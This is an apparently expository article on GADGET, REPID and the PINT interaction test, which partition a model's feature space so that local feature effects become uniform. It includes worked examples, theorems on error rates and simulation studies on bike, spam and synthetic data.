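REPID first split on $x_3$, which removed 83.5% of the risk of $x_2$. Splitting each half on $x_1$ removed another 7.4% and 6.6%. The formula implies 80%, 10% and 10%, because $x_3$ changes the slope by 16, $x_1$ changes it by 8, and the risk squares these differences. REPID didn't split on any of the three irrelevant features in the data.

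The fit is looser on real data. Herbinger and colleagues used REPID to explain how age affects predicted survival in a random forest trained on 891 passengers of the Titanic. For men in the middle and lower classes, predicted survival fell steeply from birth until age 20 to 30. For women who travelled in the upper or middle class or paid a high fare, it stayed high at every age. Cuts on sex, class, fare and port of embarkation removed 64% of the risk of age, leaving over a third of the spread within the regions.

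These regions suit age and need not suit fare. An analyst who wants to understand several features gets a different map for each one, and the maps can disagree even in a very simple model. Recall the example in which the slope of $x_1$ switches sign:

$$Y = 3X_1\,\mathbb{1}(X_3>0) - 3X_1\,\mathbb{1}(X_3\le 0) + X_3 + \text{noise}$$

REPID needs one cut to explain $x_1$, at $x_3=0$. The curves for $x_3$ jump by $6x_1$ at $x_3=0$, so their shape depends on the exact value of $x_1$. REPID never cuts on the feature it is explaining, so it has to cut on $x_1$ instead. Splitting the space into two regions removes 75% of the risk of $x_3$, and splitting it into four removes 94%.

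Adding up curves from the two maps also counts the interaction twice. Take an observation with $x_1=0.4$ and $x_3=0.6$, for which the formula gives 1.8. The curve of $x_1$ in the region $x_3>0$ contributes $3\times0.4=1.2$. The curve of $x_3$ in the region $x_1>0$ contributes $0.6+1.5=2.1$, where 1.5 is the average jump. The sum is 3.3 instead of 1.8.

### Searching for a shared cut

The analyst gives GADGET two sets of features. $S$ holds the features of interest, whose effects should become uniform within regions. $Z$ holds the features that the tree may use to split the input space. The sets can be separate, overlapping or identical. Features outside $S$ usually keep one global curve, on the assumption that they don't interact.

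A single step of the algorithm works on one region $\mathcal{A}$, which at first is the whole input space:

1. Pick a split feature $z$ from $Z$ and a threshold $t$.
2. Divide the region into $\mathcal{A}_l$, where $x_z \le t$, and $\mathcal{A}_r$, where $x_z > t$.
3. Compute the risk of every feature in $S$ in both parts, and add up all of these risks:

$$\mathcal{I}(t,z) = \sum_{j \in S}\bigl(\mathcal{R}_j(\mathcal{A}_l) + \mathcal{R}_j(\mathcal{A}_r)\bigr)$$

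4. Repeat this for every threshold on every feature in $Z$, and keep the cut with the smallest sum.

The algorithm then treats each part as a new region and repeats the process. The cuts between the top of the tree and a region together describe that region, for example as "working day and temperature above 0.47". Each observation ends up in exactly one final region.

GADGET's search follows CART, a standard method for growing decision trees, but it groups observations with similar local effects, whereas an ordinary regression tree groups observations with similar outcomes. GADGET uses the observed outcomes only indirectly, through the model trained on them. Like CART, it is greedy. It makes the best cut available at each step, so it can miss a cut that helps only when combined with a later one.

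Suppose $S$ contains only feature $j$, $Z$ contains all the others, and the local effects are centred ICE curves. The sum over $S$ then has a single term. GADGET never splits on $x_j$, so every region keeps all of its grid values. Herbinger and colleagues show that in this case GADGET minimises the same quantity as REPID.

For 500 observations and three continuous split features, the first step compares up to 1,497 cuts. GADGET-PD uses the same ICE values for all of them, and computing these values takes 30,000 predictions with 20 grid values per feature. GADGET-SD needs much more computation if a split feature is also in $S$, because the exact version recomputes its Shapley values for each candidate cut. mlr-org's *GADGET* package for the statistics language R offers the PD and ALE versions and can limit the search to a chosen number of thresholds per numeric feature.

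Adding the risks gives more influence to features whose local effects vary more in the units of the prediction. In GADGET-PD, features with more grid values also have more influence. A binary feature contributes two losses to the sum and a numeric feature with 20 grid values contributes 20, so if their curves diverge equally, the tree's first splits tend to reduce the numeric feature's risk.

A shared tree can split a feature's curve unnecessarily, as *Interpretability-by-Design with Accurate Locally Additive Models and Conditional Feature Effects* illustrates with bike rentals. Humidity interacts with no other feature in that example, but a shared tree would still split its curve by working day because the effect of hour depends on working day. GADGET avoids this problem if the analyst leaves humidity out of $S$. The 2026 paper's method instead grows one tree per feature and discards trees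 that add little once another tree has captured the same interaction.

Separate trees are also more flexible. With ten features and two levels of cuts, they can produce as many as $4^{10}$ sets of curves, about a million, compared with four for a shared tree. If five unrelated pairs of features interact, a shared tree needs at least $2^5=32$ regions to separate them all, even if one cut would be enough for each pair. But a reader of the shared tree only has to look up one region to find all the curves that apply there.

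### The switch example by hand

The switching formula shows how the search compares cuts. Let $S=Z=\{1,2,3\}$, with all features independent and uniform between −1 and 1. We ignore the noise and, to keep the numbers small, divide every risk by the number of observations and grid values in the whole dataset.

The centred ICE curves of $x_1$ are $3x_1$ for half of the observations and $-3x_1$ for the other half. Their average is zero, so the risk of $x_1$ is the mean of $9x_1^2$, which is 3. The curves of $x_3$ lie $3x_1^{(i)}$ above or below their average, so the risk of $x_3$ is also 3. The feature $x_2$ has no effect, so its risk is zero and the total risk is 6.

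| Cut | Risk left for $x_1$ | Risk left for $x_3$ | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| $x_3$ at 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| $x_1$ at 0 | 0.375 | 0.75 | 1.125 |
| $x_3$ at 0.5 | 2 | 1.5 | 3.5 |
| $x_2$ at any value | 3 | 3 | 6 |

Cutting $x_3$ at zero is the best split, because all curves of $x_1$ then have the same slope within each region and all curves of $x_3$ are parallel. This one cut also explains $x_3$, which REPID could only explain by cutting repeatedly on $x_1$. One cut is enough for both features because $x_3$ belongs to both $S$ and $Z$.

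In the second row, cutting $x_1$ at zero removes 81% of the total risk, although on both sides of the cut the slope of $x_1$ is still 3 for half of the observations and −3 for the rest. In the upper half, the centred curves are $3(x_1-0.5)$ and $-3(x_1-0.5)$. They diverge less over the shorter range, so their mean squared distance from the average falls from 3 to 0.75. Each half also keeps only half of the grid values of $x_1$, which halves the figure to 0.375.

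GADGET-PD therefore favours cuts on the features of interest, even when those cuts don't separate different effects. In this example, the correct cut still scores better. With GADGET-ALE, cutting $x_1$ would bring no improvement for $x_1$, because the derivatives remain 3 and −3 and each observation still counts once.

For this example, Herbinger and colleagues ran the search on a neural network with one hidden layer of ten units. The network explained 94% of the variance in fresh data, where noise limits any model to about 97%. GADGET-PD cut $x_3$ at −0.003 and then stopped. The cut removed 98.6% of the risk of $x_1$ and 99% of the total risk. The slopes of $x_1$ in the two regions were −2.9 and 2.93. The slopes of $x_3$ were 1.05 and 1.07, close to its true slope of 1.

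GADGET-ALE also cut at −0.003 and gave nearly the same slopes for $x_1$. For $x_3$ it gave slopes of 1.26 in the lower region and 0.98 in the upper. The slope of 1.26 is too high, probably because part of the steep ramp that the network learned at zero fell into the lower region.

### Cutting on categories

A categorical feature has no thresholds, so a cut must divide its categories into two groups. Ten categories allow 511 such divisions, and REPID tries all of them. Each additional category roughly doubles that number.

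Herbinger and colleagues' implementation of GADGET orders the categories first and cuts only between neighbours, which reduces the 511 divisions to nine. GADGET-ALE needs an order anyway. For a binary feature, the local effect is the change in the prediction when an observation switches to the other category. With more categories, GADGET-ALE compares only neighbours, so grouping categories that aren't neighbours would require recomputing the differences. In GADGET-PD, each category is a grid value, and the order doesn't affect the risk.

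For GADGET-ALE, mlr-org's R package derives the order of the categories from the data. It measures how much each pair of categories differs in the other features, then places the categories along a line so that similar ones lie close together. This order may not match the pattern of the effects that the cut should separate. Suppose the order of the seasons is winter, spring, autumn, summer, but some effect is the same in winter and summer and different in the other two. The tree then needs two cuts to separate winter and summer from spring and autumn, which produces three regions.

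### Measuring what the cuts achieve

GADGET reports reductions as shares of the risk at the top of the tree. If a cut divides a parent region $\mathcal{A}_P$ into $\mathcal{A}_l$ and $\mathcal{A}_r$, its reduction for feature $j$ is

$$I_j(\mathcal{A}_P) = \frac{\mathcal{R}_j(\mathcal{A}_P) - \mathcal{R}_j(\mathcal{A}_l) - \mathcal{R}_j(\mathcal{A}_r)}{\mathcal{R}_j(\mathcal{X})}$$

where $\mathcal{X}$ is the whole input space. Summing this over all cuts that use split feature $z$ gives $I_{z,j}$, the part of the spread in the effect of $j$ that cuts on $z$ removed. Summing over all split features gives the $R^2$ of feature $j$:

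$$R_j^2 = \sum_{z \in Z} I_{z,j} = 1 - \frac{\sum_{t} \mathcal{R}_j(\mathcal{A}_t)}{\mathcal{R}_j(\mathcal{X})}$$

Here $t$ runs over the final regions. The second form follows because each intermediate region enters the sum once as a part and once as a parent, so its risk cancels. Adding the risks of all features in $S$ before dividing gives two overall measures, $I_z$ for a single split feature and $R^2_{Tot}$ for the whole tree. An $R^2$ near 1 means the regional curves represent the local effects much better than the global curve did. $R^2$ doesn't measure how well the model predicts.

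The mlr-org documentation includes a small example with three features of interest. Using a sample of 1,000 hours, a random forest predicts bike rentals from the hour of the day, the normalised temperature, and whether it is a working day. All three features are in both $S$ and $Z$, and GADGET-ALE makes three cuts.

| Cut | Hours in region | Reduction for hour | Reduction for temperature | Reduction for working day | Total reduction |
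|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All data, by working day | 1,000 | 0.68 | 0.17 | 1.00 | 0.90 |
| Other days, at temperature 0.47 | 316 | 0.04 | 0.27 | 0 | 0.02 |
| Working days, at temperature 0.47 | 684 | 0.21 | 0.55 | 0 | 0.07 |
| Sum ($R^2$) | | 0.93 | 0.99 | 1.00 | 0.99 |

The first cut removes 90% of the total risk, but only 68% of the risk for the hour and 17% of the risk for temperature. These figures imply that working day accounted for roughly three quarters of the total risk at the start. Its risk falls to zero once each region contains only one kind of day. A feature's effects can therefore still vary a good deal within regions even when the total reduction is high, so $R_j^2$ is worth checking for each feature.

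In the same documentation, GADGET-PD also made its first cut on working day, but with a total reduction of only 0.36. Two cuts on temperature then removed 0.21 and 0.33. GADGET-PD tends to favor cuts on features of interest, which may explain part of this difference.

For centred ICE curves, $R^2$ always lies between 0 and 1. With recomputed Shapley values, it can fall outside this range, because a cut that simplifies an interaction also raises each remaining feature's share of it, which can increase the measured risk.

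The reductions can also be used to rank interactions by strength. Herbinger and colleagues compared REPID with the H-statistic, an older measure that divides the variance of a pair's interaction by the variance of the pair's joint effect. They simulated a feature $x_2$ that interacted equally with $x_1$ and $x_3$, and both methods ranked the two partners equally on average. When they reduced the main effect of $x_1$ to a tenth without changing the interactions, the H-statistic for $x_1$ rose because its denominator was smaller. REPID's ranking did not change because main effects cancel out of the risk.

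In a harder test with ten features, $x_2$ interacted nonlinearly with five others. REPID found only true interactions in both models that Herbinger and colleagues fitted. In one model, the H-statistic missed an interaction with $x_1$ in most of the 30 repetitions, possibly because $x_1$ had a large main effect.

### When to stop cutting

More cuts make the effects more uniform but leave more regions to read. Herbinger and colleagues combine three limits:

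- **Depth:** They recommend at most three to six levels of cuts, which allows between 8 and 64 final regions.
- **Region size:** Each region must keep a minimum number of observations. They used 40 in their main simulations and 100 for a larger dataset of emails.
- **Improvement:** The total reduction from a new cut must be at least $\gamma$ times the reduction from the cut just above it. They recommend values of $\gamma$ between 0.1 and 0.25.

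An analyst can also stop once $R^2_{Tot}$ reaches a chosen target.

The improvement rule can be strict after a successful first cut. In the bike example, the first cut removed 0.90 of the total risk, so $\gamma=0.15$ would require the next one to remove 0.135. Both temperature cuts remove less than that, so $R^2$ for the hour would stay at 0.68 instead of reaching 0.93. The tree made these cuts because the documentation sets $\gamma$ to 0.01. In the first REPID example, even $\gamma=0.1$ would have blocked both cuts on $x_1$, although that interaction is real. Later cuts are at a disadvantage because each one affects only part of the data, but the rule compares its risk reduction with the risk of the whole dataset.

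Herbinger and colleagues suggest values of $\gamma$ between 0.1 and 0.2 for abrupt interactions, where the first cut tends to remove a large share of the risk. For smooth interactions, the first cut usually removes less, so a small $\gamma$ sets a threshold so low that the tree keeps growing.

### What holds inside the final regions

Theorem 3 of the GADGET paper shows that the procedure can remove all interaction-related heterogeneity if the local effects are locally decomposable and no feature in $S$ interacts with a feature outside $Z$, whether in a pair or a larger group. Under these conditions, the risk of every feature in $S$ is zero in every final region after enough cuts.

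The proof groups the interactions of a feature $j$ in $S$ by the other features they involve. Those that involve any feature outside $Z$ are zero by assumption. The rest depend only on $x_j$ and on features in $Z$, which the tree can split on. As the regions become narrower along the features in $Z$, each observation's interaction approaches the regional average. The risk measures only the difference between the two, so it approaches zero.

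"Enough cuts" can mean a great many. In a finite dataset, a region with one observation always has zero risk, because a single curve equals its own average, so even cuts on an irrelevant continuous feature would eventually bring the risk to zero. The theorem therefore reveals little about trees small enough to read, and it doesn't show that the greedy search reaches zero quickly. The switch example is persuasive because one cut was enough, with about 250 observations on each side.

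Where the risk does reach zero, the effects of the features in $S$ add up. Their joint effect in a region $\mathcal{A}$ is the sum of their separate regional curves:

$$f_{S|\mathcal{A}}(x_S) = \sum_{j \in S} f_{j|\mathcal{A}}(x_j)$$

If the features outside $S$ also have no interactions, the whole model is additive within the region:

$$\hat f_{\mathcal{A}}(x) = g_0 + \sum_{j=1}^{p} f_{j|\mathcal{A}}(x_j)$$

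Here the curves are centred, and $g_0$ is a constant for the region. In the region $x_3>0$ of the switch example, the constant is 0.5 and the curves are $3x_1$ and $x_3-0.5$. For the observation with $x_1=0.4$ and $x_3=0.6$, the constant and the curves add up to $0.5+1.2+0.1=1.8$, which is exactly the formula's value. The global PD curves would give 0.6, because the curve of $x_1$ is flat over the whole dataset.

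The "decomposition of global effects" in GADGET's name refers to how the regional curves combine into the global one. If the tree never cuts on a feature, that feature's global PD curve is the average of its uncentred regional curves, weighted by the number of observations in each region. In the switch example, the regional slopes of 3 and −3 average to zero, so the global curve of $x_1$ is flat.

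Both conditions matter for reading the plots. If $Z$ lacks $x_3$, for instance, a few cuts on $x_1$ and $x_2$ cannot separate the rising curves of $x_1$ from the falling ones. If two features outside $S$ interact, the curves for $S$ can still be correct, but the sum of all the curves will not reproduce the model's predictions.

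## Which features should GADGET be given?

Putting all features into both $S$ and $Z$ guarantees that $Z$ includes every interacting feature, but it slows the search. Each extra feature adds candidate cuts and another risk to compute for every cut, so the work per step grows with the square of the number of features. Searching over 57 features takes roughly twenty times as much work as searching over 12.

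Using every feature can also produce spurious splits. Suppose the outcome depends on $x_2^2$, and $x_3$ is nearly a copy of $x_2$. A model can fit the data almost as well with the product $x_2x_3$. The real process contains no interaction, but in this model the slope of $x_2$ equals $x_3$, so the ICE curves of $x_2$ diverge and GADGET may split on $x_3$. Random noise in the training data can produce false interactions too. Friedman and Popescu argue in *Predictive learning via rule ensembles* that analysts who want to interpret interactions should not report spurious ones. For tree-based models, they suggest discouraging spurious interactions during training by rewarding repeated splits on the same feature.

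Domain knowledge is enough to choose $S$ and $Z$ when the question concerns particular features, such as how the effect of the hour depends on the type of day. It helps less in finding everything a model has learned. For that purpose, Herbinger and colleagues look for one set of interacting features and use it as both $S$ and $Z$. They use one set for both because, if the effect of $x_1$ depends on $x_2$, the effect of $x_2$ normally depends on $x_1$, so both features have heterogeneous local effects.

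### The H-statistic and its missing cutoff

One way to find such features is to score how strongly each one interacts and keep the high scorers. Besides the version for pairs, Friedman and Popescu's H-statistic has one that measures how strongly feature $j$ interacts with all the others together:

$$H_j^2 = \frac{\sum_{i=1}^{n}\Bigl(\hat f^{c}\bigl(x^{(i)}\bigr) - \hat f_j^{PD,c}\bigl(x_j^{(i)}\bigr) - \hat f_{-j}^{PD,c}\bigl(x_{-j}^{(i)}\bigr)\Bigr)^2}{\sum_{i=1}^{n}\Bigl(\hat f^{c}\bigl(x^{(i)}\bigr)\Bigr)^2}$$

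The superscript $c$ marks functions shifted to have mean zero. $\hat f_{-j}^{PD,c}$ is the partial dependence on all features except $j$, which averages the prediction over $x_j$ with the other features held fixed. The numerator measures what remains of the predictions after subtracting the effect of $j$ alone and the joint effect of the others. If $x_j$ does not interact with any other feature, the model is the sum of those two parts and $H_j^2$ is zero.

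For $f = x_1 + x_2 + x_1x_2$, with independent features that are uniform between −1 and 1, $H_1^2$ is the interaction's share of the variance, which is 1/7, or about 0.14. Adding a third feature of the same kind with the effect $5x_3$ leaves the interaction unchanged but raises the model's variance from 7/9 to 82/9, so $H_1^2$ falls to about 0.01.

An analyst therefore can't tell from the scale of 0 to 1 which values are high enough to matter. Keeping every feature with a value above zero doesn't work either, because a model fitted to a finite sample nearly always contains small accidental interactions. *Fitting Prediction Rule Ensembles with R Package pre* (2017) explains that judging whether a value differs significantly from zero requires deriving a null distribution, the range of values that would occur if there were no interactions. The H-statistic also relies on PD functions, so it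 has the same extrapolation problem as they do.

Friedman and Popescu generate this distribution from artificial datasets. They first fit an additive model $F_A$, which contains main effects but no interactions, and then give each observation a new outcome:

$$\tilde y_i = F_A\bigl(x^{(i)}\bigr) + \Bigl(y_{\pi(i)} - F_A\bigl(x^{(\pi(i))}\bigr)\Bigr)$$

Here $\pi$ is a random reordering of the observations. Each observation keeps its additive prediction but is given another observation's residual. The new outcomes have main effects and realistic noise but no interactions. Refitting the full model to many such datasets shows how large the H-statistic gets by chance.

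The GADGET paper tested the H-statistic on 5,000 simulated observations with 100 features, eight of which affected the outcome. Three of these features interacted with one another, two others interacted with each other, and the last three had only main effects. Once its average over ten artificial datasets was subtracted, the H-statistic clearly identified the five interacting features. It showed no evidence of interactions for the other three, although one of them had a strongly nonlinear effect.

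### How PINT chooses features

Herbinger and colleagues' permutation-based interaction detection (PINT) also compares the real model with models refitted to artificial data, but it uses GADGET's risk as the score and creates the data more simply. The analyst chooses a number of repetitions $s$ and a level $\alpha$, often 0.05.

1. Shuffle the outcomes $y$ among the observations and leave all feature values in place.
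2. Refit the model to the shuffled data.
3. Compute the risk of every feature over the whole input space, using the refitted model.
4. Repeat these steps $s$ times, which gives $s$ shuffled risks per feature.
5. For each feature, sort the shuffled risks from smallest to largest and take the one in position $\lceil (s+1)(1-\alpha)\rceil$ as the threshold.
6. Compute the feature's risk in the original model, and keep the feature if this risk exceeds the threshold.

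With $s=100$ and $\alpha=0.05$, the threshold is the 96th smallest value, so a feature passes only if at most four of its 100 shuffled risks are as large as its real risk. Each feature has its own threshold, so unlike the H-statistic, PINT doesn't need a general rule for what counts as a strong interaction. PINT works with centred ICE curves, ALE derivatives or Shapley values. Herbinger and colleagues use the same type of local effect for PINT as for the GADGET search that follows.

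PINT shuffles $y$, which leaves the joint distribution of the features intact. If $x_2$ and $x_3$ are near copies in the original data, they remain so in every shuffled dataset. The shuffled risks therefore include heterogeneity that the model produces because of correlations and noise. Shuffling $x_j$ instead would break its correlations with the other features and require a separate set of refits for each feature. With $y$ shuffled, one set of $s$ refits is enough for all features.

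But shuffling also destroys every main effect. PINT adapts a method that Altmann and colleagues proposed in 2010 for testing the importance of features, where this is harmless because an unimportant feature has no effect. As *Conditional variable importance for random forests* explains, shuffling the outcome corresponds to the hypothesis that the outcome is independent of all features. PINT tests only for interactions. If the true relationship is $y = x_1 + x_2 + x_3$ plus noise, there are no interactions, but the shuffled datasets lack the main effects present in the original data.

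Features can relate to the outcome in infinitely many ways without interacting, but PINT simulates only the case in which no feature has an effect. Herbinger and colleagues therefore call PINT a detection procedure rather than a formal statistical test.

Genetics offers evidence that the missing main effects can matter. In *Gene–gene interaction detection with deep learning*, Cui, El Mekkaoui and colleagues (2022) simulated a trait from real genetic data on ten genes, where six of the 45 possible pairs interacted and all ten genes could also have main effects. They trained neural networks on the data and compared three ways of generating a null distribution. Shuffling the trait itself, as PINT does, produced a null distribution that was far too low, so most pairs without an interaction looked significant. Shuffling only the residuals and leaving out the main effects had the same problem.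 The third method added the estimated main effects back to the shuffled residuals, much as Friedman and Popescu had done, and correctly rejected the false interactions.

Cui and colleagues explain that a neural network represents main effects and interactions with the same internal features. Without main effects to learn, it forms quite different representations, so its accidental interactions don't show what to expect in the original model. Their networks had a layer with one node per gene, and they measured interactions between those nodes instead of GADGET's risk. Their result is therefore a reason to be cautious about using PINT with neural networks, but it doesn't directly measure PINT's error rate. The additive baseline would also work with GADGET's risk, but would require fitting one extra model.

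### When the error rates hold

PINT can make two kinds of mistake. A false alarm, or type I error, keeps a feature that doesn't interact in the true relationship $f$. A miss, or type II error, drops a feature that does. Theorem 7 of the GADGET paper limits false alarms. If the risk of feature $j$ is zero under $f$, the probability of a false alarm is at most $\alpha + \epsilon$, where

$$\epsilon = \max_{t>0}\Bigl[\mathbb{P}\bigl(\mathcal{R}_j(\hat f_{\text{real}}) > t\bigr) - \mathbb{P}\bigl(\mathcal{R}_j(\hat f_{\text{shuffled}}) > t\bigr)\Bigr]$$

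Here $\mathcal{R}_j(\hat f_{\text{real}})$ is the feature's risk in a model fitted to the real outcomes, and $\mathcal{R}_j(\hat f_{\text{shuffled}})$ is its risk in a model fitted to shuffled ones. The term $\epsilon$ is the most by which the probability of exceeding any given risk is higher with real outcomes than with shuffled ones. PINT sets the threshold so that a shuffled risk exceeds it with probability at most $\alpha$. The real risk therefore exceeds it with probability at most $\alpha + \epsilon$.

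If the model is no more likely to learn spurious interactions for feature $j$ from the real data than from shuffled data, $\epsilon$ is zero and PINT is a valid test. Herbinger and colleagues think this is usually the case, since most models pick up fewer spurious effects when there are real ones to learn. They conjecture that false alarms usually occur less often than $\alpha$. But the networks of Cui and colleagues picked up more spurious interactions from the real data. We can't tell from the theorem which behaviour to expect, because $\epsilon$ depends on the learning algorithm and the data.

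Theorem 8 concerns misses. It says that the probability of missing a real interaction approaches zero as the sample grows, under two conditions:

$$\mathbb{P}\Bigl(\sup_x \bigl|\hat f_{\text{shuffled}}(x) - \mathbb{E}[Y]\bigr| > \delta\Bigr) \to 0 \;\text{ for every } \delta>0, \qquad \mathbb{P}\bigl(\mathcal{R}_j(\hat f_{\text{real}}) > c\bigr) \to 1 \;\text{ for some } c>0$$

The condition on the left requires all the model's predictions to approach the mean outcome when there is nothing to learn. The shuffled risks and the threshold then shrink towards zero. The condition on the right requires the real model to capture at least part of the interaction, so that its risk stays above some fixed level $c$. Eventually the threshold falls below $c$ and the feature passes. A model that keeps fitting noise however much data it receives violates the condition on the left.

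### Tests with known interactions

Herbinger and colleagues checked the error rates on data from

$$Y = \beta X_1X_2 + \text{noise}$$

with four independent features, all uniform between −1 and 1, and noise with variance 1. They varied $\beta$ from 0 to 3 in steps of 0.25. For each value they drew 500 observations, fitted a support vector machine (a model that predicts from an observation's similarity to training examples), and ran PINT with $s=100$ and $\alpha=0.05$. They repeated this 1,000 times.

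At $\beta=0$ the outcome is pure noise, and PINT kept each feature in about 5% of the runs, as it should. As $\beta$ increased, it kept $x_1$ and $x_2$ more often, eventually in nearly every run. The interaction accounts for a tenth of the outcome's variance at $\beta=1$ and half at $\beta=3$.

False alarms for $x_3$ and $x_4$ fell from 5% to zero. With a strong interaction to learn, the model made little use of these irrelevant features, so their real risks were tiny. The shuffled data had no real pattern to fit, so the model sometimes learned random effects of $x_3$ and $x_4$, which raised their thresholds. Herbinger and colleagues expected PINT to be cautious in this way. However, these runs don't test PINT's most questionable simplification, because the formula has no main effects ($x_1x_2$ averages to zero over either feature).

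A second set of simulations included main effects and correlated features:

$$Y = X_1 + X_2 + X_3 - \beta X_1X_2$$

Here $x_3$ affects the outcome but interacts with nothing. Herbinger and colleagues set its correlation with $x_2$ to zero, about 0.5 or about 0.9, and varied $\beta$ from 0.75 to 2, with and without a little noise. In 1,000 repetitions of each setting, the false alarm rate never exceeded 5%, even for $x_3$ at the highest correlation. So for this type of model, linear main effects didn't cause the trouble that Cui and colleagues found in neural networks.

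PINT missed some interactions, particularly when $\beta$ was small and the correlation high. The ALE version was the weakest. At $\beta=0.75$ it missed the interaction even with independent features, while the versions based on ICE curves and Shapley values detected it. Herbinger and colleagues suspect that the choice of intervals is the cause, since ALE is more sensitive to that choice than PD is to the number of grid values.

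### What PINT changes in the regions

To test whether PINT improves GADGET's splits, Herbinger and colleagues used the same formula with $\beta=2$ and no noise. They made $x_3$ a noisy copy of $x_2$, with a correlation of about 0.9, and added an irrelevant feature $x_4$. A model could easily learn an interaction between $x_1$ and $x_3$ instead of the one between $x_1$ and $x_2$. They ran 30 repetitions with 300 observations and 30 with 500, again using support vector machines.

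PINT rejected $x_3$ and $x_4$ every time and kept $x_1$ and $x_2$ except in a few runs with ALE. The H-statistic was above zero even for $x_4$, and high enough for $x_3$ that some cutoffs would have kept it.

Without PINT, all three versions of GADGET made some cuts on $x_3$ and, in some cases, on $x_4$. These two features had more influence in the smaller samples. With PINT, GADGET could cut only on $x_1$ and $x_2$. The table shows how this changed the results for 300 observations, with $R^2$ averaged over the repetitions.

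| Version | $R^2$ of $x_1$, without → with PINT | $R^2$ of $x_2$, without → with PINT | Median number of regions, without → with PINT |
|---|---|---|---|
| GADGET-PD | 0.94 → 0.92 | 0.84 → 0.80 | 4 → 3 |
| GADGET-ALE | 0.83 → 0.83 | 0.83 → 0.82 | 7.5 → 7 |
| GADGET-SD | 0.93 → 0.93 | 0.90 → 0.90 | 5 → 4.5 |

Herbinger and colleagues conclude that PINT gives shallower trees, but the difference is small. The median number of regions fell by at most one, and with 500 observations it fell only for GADGET-ALE, from 7 to 6.5. More usefully, $x_3$ no longer appears in the descriptions of the regions, and the regional curves fit about as well as before. However, PINT does harm when it misses a feature. With ALE, at least one tree had no splits after PINT, whereas every tree without PINT had at least four regions.

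### Where correlated features mislead PINT

PINT raised too many false alarms when a spurious interaction was easier to learn than the real one. In an example that Herbinger and colleagues built to show this, $x_3$ is almost exactly $\exp(x_2)$, and the outcome is

$$Y = \beta X_1\exp(X_2) + \text{noise}$$

The true relationship doesn't involve $x_3$. But the product $\beta x_1x_3$ gives nearly the same values, and a model can learn it more easily than the curved function of $x_2$. The support vector machine probably learned this product, and PINT kept $x_3$ in far more runs than the intended 5%. The shuffled data has no such shortcut, so the threshold for $x_3$ stayed low. In Theorem 7's terms, $\epsilon$ was well above zero.

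Whether this counts as a mistake depends on what the analyst wants to explain. If the model's predictions depend on $x_1x_3$, an audit of the model should report that interaction, even if it is absent from the process that generated the data. GADGET describes the fitted model, but PINT's error rates refer to the true relationship, so screening with PINT can leave out an interaction that the model contains.

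Nonlinear main effects can lead PINT to select features that don't interact when features are strongly correlated. In their second set of simulations, Herbinger and colleagues replaced the linear terms with $x_1^2 + x_2^3 + \exp(x_3)$ and kept the interaction $-\beta x_1x_2$. The PD and SD versions made no errors when the correlation between $x_2$ and $x_3$ was zero or 0.5. At 0.9, the false alarm rate rose above 5%, most of all for PD and for large $\beta$. A model that has learned curved effects tends to oscillate where it extrapolates, which makes ICE curves diverge and raises the risk of selecting features that don't interact. This is a reason to avoid the PD version of PINT when features are strongly correlated, although the ALE version finds weak interactions less reliably.

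All of these tests used support vector machines. Herbinger and colleagues also apply PINT to random forests, but they report no comparable check against known interactions for those models.

### Filtering a dataset with many features

For larger datasets, Herbinger and colleagues filter the features with a method that needs less computation before they run PINT. Their example is a collection of 4,601 emails with 57 numeric features. Most of these give the frequency of a word or character, and three describe runs of capital letters. A random forest of 500 trees classified the emails as spam or not spam with an error of 4.8%. The features had few correlations, so Herbinger and colleagues used the PD version throughout.

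They first computed the risk of every feature in the original model and plotted the values in decreasing order. A feature with a risk near zero has at most a main effect, so it can be left out of GADGET. They placed the cutoff at the last clear drop before the values levelled off near zero, which left 30 features. This choice is partly subjective, and they suggest keeping enough features to cover a set percentage of the total risk as an alternative, as analysts do in principal component analysis.

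PINT then reduced the 30 features to 12, using 200 repetitions and $\alpha=0.05$. This significance level applies to each feature separately, so even if none of the 30 interacted and PINT were exactly calibrated, one or two would still pass by chance.

Most of PINT's computation goes into the refits. Retraining this forest 200 times means growing 100,000 trees, and retraining a large neural network that many times could be impractical. The first filter reduces the number of predictions but not the number of refits. With 20 grid values, computing the risk of one feature takes 92,020 predictions, so dropping 27 features before 200 refits avoids nearly 500 million predictions. PINT also requires the training data and the means to retrain the model. GADGET needs only predictions, so an outside auditor may be able to run GADGET on a company's model but not PINT. mlr-org's R package has optional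 settings for the features of interest and the split features, but its documentation doesn't mention PINT.

With the 12 remaining features as both $S$ and $Z$, GADGET produced five regions and removed 67% of the features' combined risk. It first separated emails with many dollar signs, which are typical of spam. In that region, the frequency of "edu" strongly influenced the prediction. Emails with few dollar signs and only short runs of capitals were mostly not spam, but the predicted probability of spam rose if they often contained "remove" or "credit". GADGET split emails with few dollar signs and longer runs of capitals into the other three regions, using the frequencies of "remove" and of exclamation marks.

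The two filters cut the number of plots from 57 to 12, each with five regional curves. Nobody knows the true interactions in these emails, so the example can't show whether PINT kept the right 12. The 67% figure also excludes the 18 features that passed the first filter but failed PINT. Their ICE curves still differed visibly in shape, and their global curves may hide some of that variation. A feature that fails PINT can also be useful for splitting, as temperature was in the bike data, so an analyst may want to use domain knowledge to add some features to $Z$.

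## Does GADGET recover interactions that are known in advance?

On real data, nobody knows which regions are correct. Herbinger and colleagues therefore tested GADGET on simulated data, where the formula behind the outcome determines the right answer. One study gradually increases the correlation between two features in the switch example. The other nests several switches, which creates five true regions. GADGET usually found the right split features in both. It did worst when it used the ICE curves of a neural network trained on strongly correlated features, and when it kept the old Shapley values after a cut.

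### The switch example with correlated features

The right answer in the switch example is a single cut at $x_3=0$, where the slope of $x_1$ changes from −3 to 3. To introduce correlation, Herbinger and colleagues built $x_1$ partly out of $x_3$:

$$X_1 = c\,X_3 + (1-c)\,U$$

Here $U$ is independent of $X_3$, and both are uniform between −1 and 1. Values of $c$ between 0 and 0.7 gave correlations of 0, 0.4, 0.7 and 0.9. For each correlation, Herbinger and colleagues drew 1,000 observations and fitted a generalized additive model (GAM) and the small neural network from the original switch example. A GAM adds up smooth terms, and this one included a term for the correct interaction. They ran GADGET with all three features as both $S$ and $Z$ and with $\gamma=0.2$, and repeated the experiment for a total of 30 runs.

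Up to a correlation of 0.7, all three versions of GADGET cut only on $x_3$ in every run, whichever model they explained. These cuts removed between 75% and 100% of the total risk. Differences appeared at a correlation of 0.9:

| Version | First cut on $x_3$, GAM | First cut on $x_3$, neural network | Range of split points, neural network |
|---|---|---|---|
| GADGET-PD | 97% | 70% | 0.19 |
| GADGET-ALE | 100% | 100% | 0.10 |
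| GADGET-SD | 100% | 97% | 0.15 |

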